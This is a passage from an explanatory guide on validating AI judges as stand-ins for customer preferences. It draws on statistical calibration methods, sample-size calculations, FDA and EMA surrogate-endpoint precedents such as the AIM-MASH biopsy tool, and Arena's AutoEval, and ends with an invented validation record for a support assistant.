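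The main weakness of this approach is that a small pilot estimates ρ² imprecisely. An estimate of 0.7 from 50 pairs has a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0.53 to 0.82. If the true value is 0.5, the 65 human ratings in Kim's example give the precision of about 126 ratings instead of 200. The final estimate is still unbiased, and its confidence interval will reflect the lower precision, but the study may be too small to answer its question. Kim advises planning with a deliberately low value of ρ².

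### Reuse a calibration and test it on each new system

A company that compares many versions of a system may not want to collect a full set of human labels for each one. Landesberg and Narayan propose a method called Causal Judge Evaluation, which learns a calibration from one system's labels, applies it to other systems, and tests it on each new system with a small human sample.

1. People label a random part of one system's responses. The team fits a curve that converts the judge's score into the expected human score. The curve may never fall as the judge's score rises, which prevents small samples from producing absurd shapes. The team can also include features such as response length, so that long and short responses with the same judge score get different predictions.
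2. The judge scores the new system's responses, and the curve converts the scores.
3. People label a small sample of the new system's responses. If their average differs significantly from the curve's prediction, the team learns a new curve for that system or declines to report a score for it.

The third step is the test on mean residuals described earlier, repeated for every system.

The Chatbot Arena experiment described earlier tested this by comparing five systems, including the deliberately unhelpful one. GPT-4.1 nano was the judge, and GPT-5, which cost about 16 times as much per label, supplied the reference labels in place of people. The experiment therefore tests only whether the statistics can recover the expensive model's score from the cheaper model's, not whether either model agrees with people.

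The researchers drew 50 random samples and calculated 95% confidence intervals from the judge's raw scores. None of the intervals contained the true value, because they were narrow and centred on the wrong number. When the researchers calibrated the scores but treated the calibration curve as exact, the intervals contained the true value only 15% to 52% of the time. The rate rose to about 95% when they added the average residual from labelled responses, as in prediction-powered inference, and refitted the curve on each of many resampled datasets. With labels on 5% of prompts, uncertainty about the curve made up around 90% of the total variance, so ignoring it made the intervals far too narrow.

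With 5,000 prompts and reference labels on 5% of them, the method ordered 99% of pairs of systems correctly, at a fourteenth of the cost of labelling everything with GPT-5, excluding the third step's checks. Across all sample sizes, it ordered 94% of pairs correctly, compared with 91% for the judge's raw scores, so calibration improved the ranking much less than it improved the intervals. The five systems form only ten pairs, four of which include the unhelpful system, which scored far below the rest.

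The unhelpful system failed the check by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1 but was still ranked correctly, because even its inflated score was the lowest. With two closely matched versions, an error a tenth as large could change the winner. In a separate test on programming tasks, the check also detected that GPT-4o-mini overrated its own code by 0.065. Unit tests supplied the correct verdicts, so this result doesn't depend on another model's opinion.

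A team can also correct a judge through its sensitivity and specificity, which Schultzberg suggests estimating from human labels on each version. Solving the earlier formula for the human win rate gives

human win rate = (judge's win rate + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

For the 300 messages above, Se is 0.863 and Sp is 0.735, so the estimate is 52.7%. The Se/Sp method divides by a number well below 1, which magnifies sampling error. Landesberg and Narayan compared it with their own calibration method on preference pairs, and calibration gave intervals nine times narrower. But calibration was off by up to 14 points when the share of wins differed between the labelled data and the new data, while the Se/Sp method stayed almost unbiased. A company that reuses old labels for a much better or worse version should therefore use the Se/Sp method or collect new labels.

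### How many labels a check needs

Landesberg and Narayan recommend 50 to 200 labels to check each new system. That is enough to catch an error of 0.31, but the support company has to worry about much smaller ones. Suppose it knows from a long record that the judge's win rate is 6 points too high, and it wants to notice if the gap has moved by 5 points. At 80% agreement, the gap between the two verdicts on a single message has a variance of about 0.20. For an 80% chance of detecting the shift with a test at the 5% level, the company needs

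7.85 × 0.20 / 0.05² ≈ 630 comparisons

where 7.85 is the standard factor for that combination of power and significance level. Measuring the gap from a calibrated prediction instead of the raw verdict lowers the variance to about 0.16 and the number to about 500. With 200 labels and a calibrated prediction, the company would miss a 5-point shift more often than not.

The table gives the number of comparisons for other cases, using raw verdicts.

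| Shift to detect | 70% agreement | 80% agreement | 90% agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 2,600 | 1,700 | 870 |
| 5 points | 940 | 630 | 310 |
| 10 points | 240 | 160 | 80 |

These numbers assume that the company knows the old gap almost exactly. If it measured that gap on only 300 messages, the standard error is 2.6 points, so no number of new labels would give an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point shift. If the old and new samples are the same size, each needs about 1,260 comparisons to give that chance. The company needs the same number on each version to detect that the judge favours one of them by 5 points.

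With 630 comparisons, the 95% interval for the gap extends about 3.5 points either way, so even if the old calibration passes, the company should ask whether a shift of that size would change its decision. If the calibration fails, the company can discard it and use the 630 random votes to correct the new version's win rate as estimated from 10,000 judge verdicts. The corrected estimate has a standard error of 1.6 points.

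## Approve a limited use and keep checking it

The support company's evidence covers one judge, one kind of change and one group of customers. By next year, the provider may have replaced the judge's model, engineers may want to test bigger changes, and customers may expect different things. Medical regulators have a similar problem with surrogate measures and accept them only for a stated purpose. They can also approve a drug provisionally while its maker collects better evidence.

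### State what the approval covers

The FDA calls the stated purpose a *context of use*. According to the FDA's *Context of Use*, it names the type of biomarker (a measurable sign of health or disease) and the decision the biomarker will inform, such as which patients may join a trial. The FDA's *Context of Use Transcript* adds that a full statement lists the conditions under which the approval holds, and that the context determines how much evidence the agency requires.

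Such an approval can be narrow. The FDA accepts total kidney volume, together with age and kidney function, as a way to select patients for trials in polycystic kidney disease. That approval doesn't cover using kidney volume to show that a drug works. Applicants often lack the evidence for a broad use, so the FDA suggests starting with a limited one and expanding it as evidence accumulates. The support company could likewise start with wording edits for messages about cards and deliveries.

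Approvals sometimes cover more uses than the evidence supports. In 2021 the FDA approved the drug Aduhelm for all Alzheimer's patients, although its maker had tested it only on people with early disease and mild symptoms. A company makes the same mistake if it validates a judge on delivery questions and then uses it for disputed payments.

### How provisional approvals of cancer drugs turned out

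Since 1992 the FDA has been able to approve a drug for a serious disease before anyone knows whether it helps patients live longer or feel better. Under this *accelerated approval*, the drug must improve a surrogate that is "reasonably likely to predict clinical benefit", and its maker must then run trials to confirm the benefit. The FDA approved bevacizumab for breast cancer this way.

*Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* (Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff, 2024) used public FDA data to follow 129 accelerated approvals from 2013 to 2023, counting each use of a drug separately. Of the 46 with more than five years of follow-up, 29 (63%) had become regular approvals, 10 (22%) had left the market, and 7 (15%) still had no final decision. Confirmatory trials had shown longer survival or better quality of life for only 20 of the 46 (43%).

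The FDA often accepted another surrogate as confirmation, so some approvals became regular without evidence of such a benefit. Of the 48 conversions in the study, 19 were based on overall survival, 28 were based on progression-free survival or tumour response, and one went ahead despite a negative trial. In 30 of the 48, the regular approval was for a different use from the original one, such as an earlier stage of treatment. The support company would repeat the first error if it confirmed its judge with a second AI judge, and the second error if it used customers' votes on a different kind of message.

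Over a longer period, *Predictors of withdrawal of anticancer drug indications granted accelerated approval* counted 167 accelerated approvals from 1992 to 2022. By August 2024, the FDA had converted 102 to regular approval, 31 had been withdrawn after a median of 3.8 years, and 34 were unresolved.

*Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* (Naci, Shahzad and colleagues, 2025) estimated how this affected patients on Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people. About 179,000 of them received a drug while its approval was provisional. Of these, 17% received it for a use that was later withdrawn, and 45% for a use with a demonstrated survival benefit. Early access added an estimated 76,000 years of life, but three approvals accounted for 68% of that gain.

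These figures show that "reasonably likely" was often too optimistic, even when experts had reviewed the surrogate. Some trials were unfinished, so the figures don't show that the remaining drugs were useless. Slow confirmation was also a bad sign. In *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines*, drugs with a survival benefit reached regular approval after a median of 2.2 years, compared with 3.7 years for the others.

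A law passed in December 2022 lets the FDA require that the confirmatory trial be under way before approving the drug. The FDA's draft guidance *Accelerated Approval and Considerations for Determining Whether a Confirmatory Trial is Underway* (2025) says the agency generally intends to require this. The trial must have a realistic completion date, be making satisfactory progress and have enrolled its first participants. Drug makers must report on the trial about every 180 days, and the FDA can use a faster procedure to withdraw approval if they don't run it diligently. The support company can copy this by scheduling and paying for its customer checks before it relies on the judge, and ending the approval if a check doesn't take place.

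### An AI tool that reads liver biopsies

The closest medical precedent for an AI judge is AIM-MASH, which regulators' documents call by its older name, AIM-NASH. It scores liver biopsies from patients with MASH, a severe fatty liver disease. Pathologists normally grade fat, inflammation, cell damage and scarring by eye, and they often disagree. The tool replaces part of the pathologist's reading, much as an AI judge replaces a customer's comparison of two replies.

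The European Medicines Agency's *Qualification opinion for Artificial Intelligence-Based Measurement of Non-alcoholic Steatohepatitis Histology* (2025) accepts an AI tool as an aid to a single pathologist in mid- and late-stage MASH trials. The pathologist can use it to decide who enters a trial and to measure whether the drug worked. The opinion covers only the current, locked version, used with slides scanned on one named scanner model.

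The tool's maker, PathAI, compared the tool's scores with a consensus of two expert readers, with a third to settle disagreements. Individual pathologists read the same slides, and PathAI set in advance how much worse than these pathologists the tool could perform and still be acceptable. The tool matched the consensus about as well as the individual pathologists did on fat and scarring, and better than they did on inflammation and cell damage, where pathologists disagree most.

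Before this validation, PathAI had tested the tool on trials that were not in its training data. One of them tested a type of drug that was also absent from that data, which is similar to testing an AI judge on a new kind of change. PathAI also submitted publications in which researchers had used the tool to rescore finished trials. The agency concluded that rescoring made the results clearer without adding bias. This finding matters more than agreement on single slides, because a trial has to estimate a drug's effect.

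In December 2025, AIM-MASH became the first AI drug development tool to receive FDA qualification. The FDA (2025) based its decision on evidence that pathologists using the tool matched expert consensus about as well as pathologists working alone. The agency left pathologists who use the tool fully responsible for the final reading.

The tool has more influence than the word "aid" suggests. A pathologist who would give a score one point higher or lower still accepts the tool's score. The slide goes to a second pathologist only if the first pathologist's score differs from the tool's by two points, and if the two pathologists can't agree, the first one's score stands. Trials in this disease commonly count a one-stage improvement in scarring as success, so the tool's score can determine whether a patient counts as improved.

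The European agency noted that trials might therefore rely mainly on the tool's scores, and advised drug makers to check whether the estimated drug effect depends on who scored the rejected slides. Rejections have been very rare so far, perhaps because the tool is accurate or because pathologists defer to a score they have already seen. Many annotators were willing to defer in this way when Zheng and colleagues showed them GPT-4's judgment.

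*Artificial intelligence surrogates for treatment effect estimation with before-and-after data* (Dean, Neufeld and colleagues, 2026) explains why regulators could accept this substitution more easily than most. An accurate model can stand in for a pathologist's reading of a biopsy because the slide contains everything the pathologist would have used. A model that predicts heart failure from an electrical recording of the heart needs the further assumption that the treatment's whole effect on heart failure shows up in the recording, and nobody can test that assumption without patient outcomes.

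A preference judge is more like the biopsy reader, since it can be given the same replies the customer sees. But pathologists apply a written scale and can settle disagreements by consensus, whereas customers may want different things. Correctly predicting a customer's preference also doesn't prove that the customer's problem stays solved, just as an accurate biopsy score doesn't prove that a patient will avoid liver failure.

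### Provisional ratings on Arena

In July 2026 Arena began publishing provisional ratings of new AI models under the label "AutoEval". It uses a reward model trained on millions of votes from Arena users. To rate a new model, Arena has it answer prompts from live comparisons that other models have already answered. The reward model scores the new response and an existing one, and the difference between the scores becomes a fractional vote, such as 0.6 for the new model. Arena combines these votes with human votes on other models to calculate a rating in under an hour, then updates it once enough people have voted on the new model.

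To test AutoEval, Arena trained a reward model on votes up to the end of April 2026 and used it to rate every model released afterwards. The resulting ranking correlated above 0.98 with the later human ranking, and most ratings fell well within the human ratings' margins of error. In head-to-head comparisons among more than 40 models, AutoEval chose the better model over 90% of the time when the true gap exceeded 10 rating points, and every time when it exceeded 15.

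This is good evidence that the method can rank new models, because the test used models that didn't exist when the reward model was trained. The method also separates models that are fairly close. On an Elo-type scale like Arena's, a 10-point gap means the better model wins about 51.4% of comparisons.

The correlation is weaker evidence about the order of models ranked close together. If 0.98 is a Spearman rank correlation across 40 models, they could still be about two places out of position on average. Human votes couldn't separate models within 5 points of each other either. Like correlations from other rankings of whole models, this one is also weak evidence about rewrites of a single assistant.

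A high correlation may also weaken over time. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* reported a correlation of 0.98 too, but the benchmark's agreement with Arena's human ranking later fell. Arena calls human preferences "a moving target" and trains on both recent and old votes. Developers could also weaken the correlation by tuning their models to the reward model, and a test on models released before AutoEval existed can't measure that effect.

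Arena also suggests using AutoEval to shortlist models before a full human evaluation. Voters may never compare the models left off the shortlist, so nobody would discover if AutoEval had underrated them.

### Why a judge's decline can go unnoticed

The same gap appears when a company lets a judge decide alone. In Schultzberg's invented example of a support assistant, the team adopts changes with large judged gains, rejects those with large judged losses and tests the rest on users. The team therefore learns the real effects only of the changes it tests. If changes with large judged gains stop helping users, the test results may look the same as before. Schultzberg proves that those results are compatible with any failure rate among the changes adopted without testing, from 0% to 100%.

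In a simulation, engineers proposed 150 changes in each period, and the rule adopted about 19. From the seventh period on, changes helped users less the further their judged gain exceeded 2 points, as might happen if engineers learned to write for the judge. The share of adopted changes that did no good rose from about 6% to 31%, although the rule was meant to keep it below 10%.

Monitoring the changes that still went to users hardly helped. A statistical monitor on those results detected the problem in 1.7% of runs, less often than it had raised a false alarm before the problem began (4.7%). When the team instead tested a random 40% of the adopted changes on users, the same kind of monitor detected the problem in 96% of runs, after a median of 3.5 periods, or roughly 27 audited changes. The average number of harmful changes adopted after the problem began fell from 59 to 23 per run.

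Schultzberg also tried adding the audit results to the record and recalculating the threshold. This reduced harmful adoptions only to 31, and 36% of adopted changes did no good. After the break, no rule that relied on the judge alone could have brought that share below 21%. A company whose audit fails should therefore go back to human tests until it understands the cause.

The company must choose which changes to audit at random. If engineers choose them, they might pick the ones they are proud of or the ones that already look suspicious. The company should also audit some rejected changes, because a good rewrite that the judge wrongly rejects would otherwise go unnoticed.

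Preferences are easier to audit than live outcomes. If the company stores both versions' replies to a random set of messages, customers can compare them with the baseline weeks later, so an audit need not delay adoption. For each audited rewrite, the company compares the effect measured from customers' preferences with the effect predicted from the judge. It can then use the mean-residual test to see which version the error comes from.

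Suppose the adopted rewrites are predicted to gain 3 points on average, and their true effects vary around the predictions with a standard deviation of 1.9 points. With 1,000 votes on each version and a one-sided test at the 5% level, six audits give about an 80% chance of detecting that the average gain has vanished. Those audits require 12,000 votes, which cost $3,600 at 30 cents each. Detecting that the gain has halved, with the same probability, takes about 24 audits. If the company checks the results after every audit, it needs a test designed for repeated checking, as in Schultzberg's simulation, or false alarms will accumulate.

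### Events that end an approval

An approval should name in advance the events that end it. When one occurs, customers' votes decide again until the company has new evidence.

- **The judge changes.** A new model, prompt or sampling setting makes it a different measurement. The European Medicines Agency warned that major changes to AIM-MASH might require a new qualification, and asked for documentation of even minor ones. A provider may also update a model without changing its name, so the company should rerun the judge every month on a few hundred stored pairs and look for verdicts that have shifted.
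- **Engineers make a new kind of change.** A record of wording edits doesn't cover a new tool or a new underlying model.
- **The customers or their messages change.** Expansion into another country or language needs new votes, as does a new group of customers with different needs.
- **Someone optimises against the judge.** This includes training on its verdicts and generating many drafts to keep the one it scores highest. Past rewrites made without this pressure are no longer a guide.
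- **An audit fails or doesn't take place.** A missed audit leaves the company without the evidence on which the approval depended.

The company can replace the judge inexpensively by testing the new one on stored replies that customers have already labelled, provided that engineers didn't use those labels to adjust its prompt. Stored labels can't show whether customers' tastes have since changed, so the approval should also have an expiry date, and the company should ask some customers to vote again on old pairs before renewing it.

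### Match the evidence to the cost of a mistake

In FDA's draft *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making*, the last step in assessing a model is to determine whether it is adequate for its context of use. RAPS's *AI in drug development* reports that the assessment's strictness depends on that context and on the risk the model poses. The agency also prefers direct evidence. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026) notes that the new draft makes clinical endpoints the first choice "when feasible" and surrogates an alternative. A survival trial may take years, but customers can compare replies within days, so the support company has less excuse for relying on a surrogate.

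A rough calculation shows when to ask them. Let p be the chance that a change the judge favours is harmful, q the chance that customers' votes would reveal it, and L the loss if the company adopts it. The votes are worth their cost, C, including any delay, if

p × q × L > C

Suppose p is 10%, q is 60% and the votes cost $1,900. If a bad rewrite would cost $5,000 before the company could withdraw it, the votes prevent an expected loss of $300, so an approved judge can decide alone. If the rewrite would cost $40,000, the votes prevent an expected loss of $2,400, and the company should collect them. The company needs a past record to estimate p, so it can't use this calculation to justify relying on an untested judge.

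A validation should end in one of four verdicts. The table's minimum numbers are rough guides from Schultzberg's and Arawjo's simulations.

| Verdict | What the judge may do | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Replace | Decide alone when its effect passes the threshold, with random audits | At least 100 past changes of the same kind, accurate predictions for the newest ones, and no sign of a harmful one-sided error |
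| Replace with correction | Label every reply, while customers label a random sample from both versions in each comparison | A squared correlation (ρ²) of at least 0.2 with customers' verdicts, and enough votes to detect an effect that matters |
| Screen only | Choose which changes customers test first | Some 20 to 50 past changes in which larger judge effects went with larger human effects |
| Do not use | Nothing | Neither kind of relationship is visible, or customers' own choices are too unstable to test the judge |

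"Replace with correction" needs a shorter record than "replace" because each comparison includes its own human labels. Those labels will also show any decline in the judge in the comparisons that the company runs.

### A validation record for the support assistant

Every detail in the one-page record below is invented. The judge does well on most tests, but 40 rewrites are too few to let it decide alone, and a mistake would be serious enough to justify collecting customers' votes. The approval excludes messages about fees because the judge misses many false statements about them.

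| Item | Entry (invented) |
|---|---|
| Judge | Fixed model version, prompt 7; sees the delivery record; reads each pair in both orders |
| Intended use | Compare versions of the assistant's instructions on English-language messages about cards and deliveries |
| Not covered | Fees, disputed payments, new tools, new models, training |
| True endpoint | Preference of customers who can see the delivery record and don't know which version wrote the reply |
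| Decision | Adopt a rewrite for all customers; a bad one costs about $40,000 before the company can withdraw it |
| Stability of customers' votes | The same customer repeats a choice after a week on 85% of pairs; two customers agree on 78% |
| Agreement with the judge | 80% of single votes on 1,000 replies; ρ² = 0.36 |
| One-sided error | In the latest rewrite, the new version's mean residual was 0.8 points below the old version's (95% interval: 2.8 below to 1.2 above); the limit is 3 below |
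| Past changes | 40 wording edits; corrected R² of 0.60 (95% interval: 0.25 to 0.85); human effects about half the size of judge effects |
| Surrogate threshold effect | +5 points, for a 90% chance of a human gain |
| Planted errors | The judge catches 92% of wrong delivery dates and 58% of false statements about fees |
| Customer groups | Extra votes from customers who need step-by-step instructions; their effect reported separately |
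| Second outcome | Repeat contacts within seven days must not rise by more than 1 point |
| Votes for each comparison | 3,200 customer votes and 10,000 judge verdicts on each version, for about $1,900 in total |
| Other checks | Judge rerun monthly on 300 stored pairs; new customer votes on those pairs before renewal |
| Approval ends | New judge version or prompt, new kind of change, new customers or messages, optimisation against the judge, or a failed or missed check |
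| Expiry | 1 June 2027; the company may consider "replace" once it has 100 wording edits on record |
| **Verdict** | **Replace with correction** |
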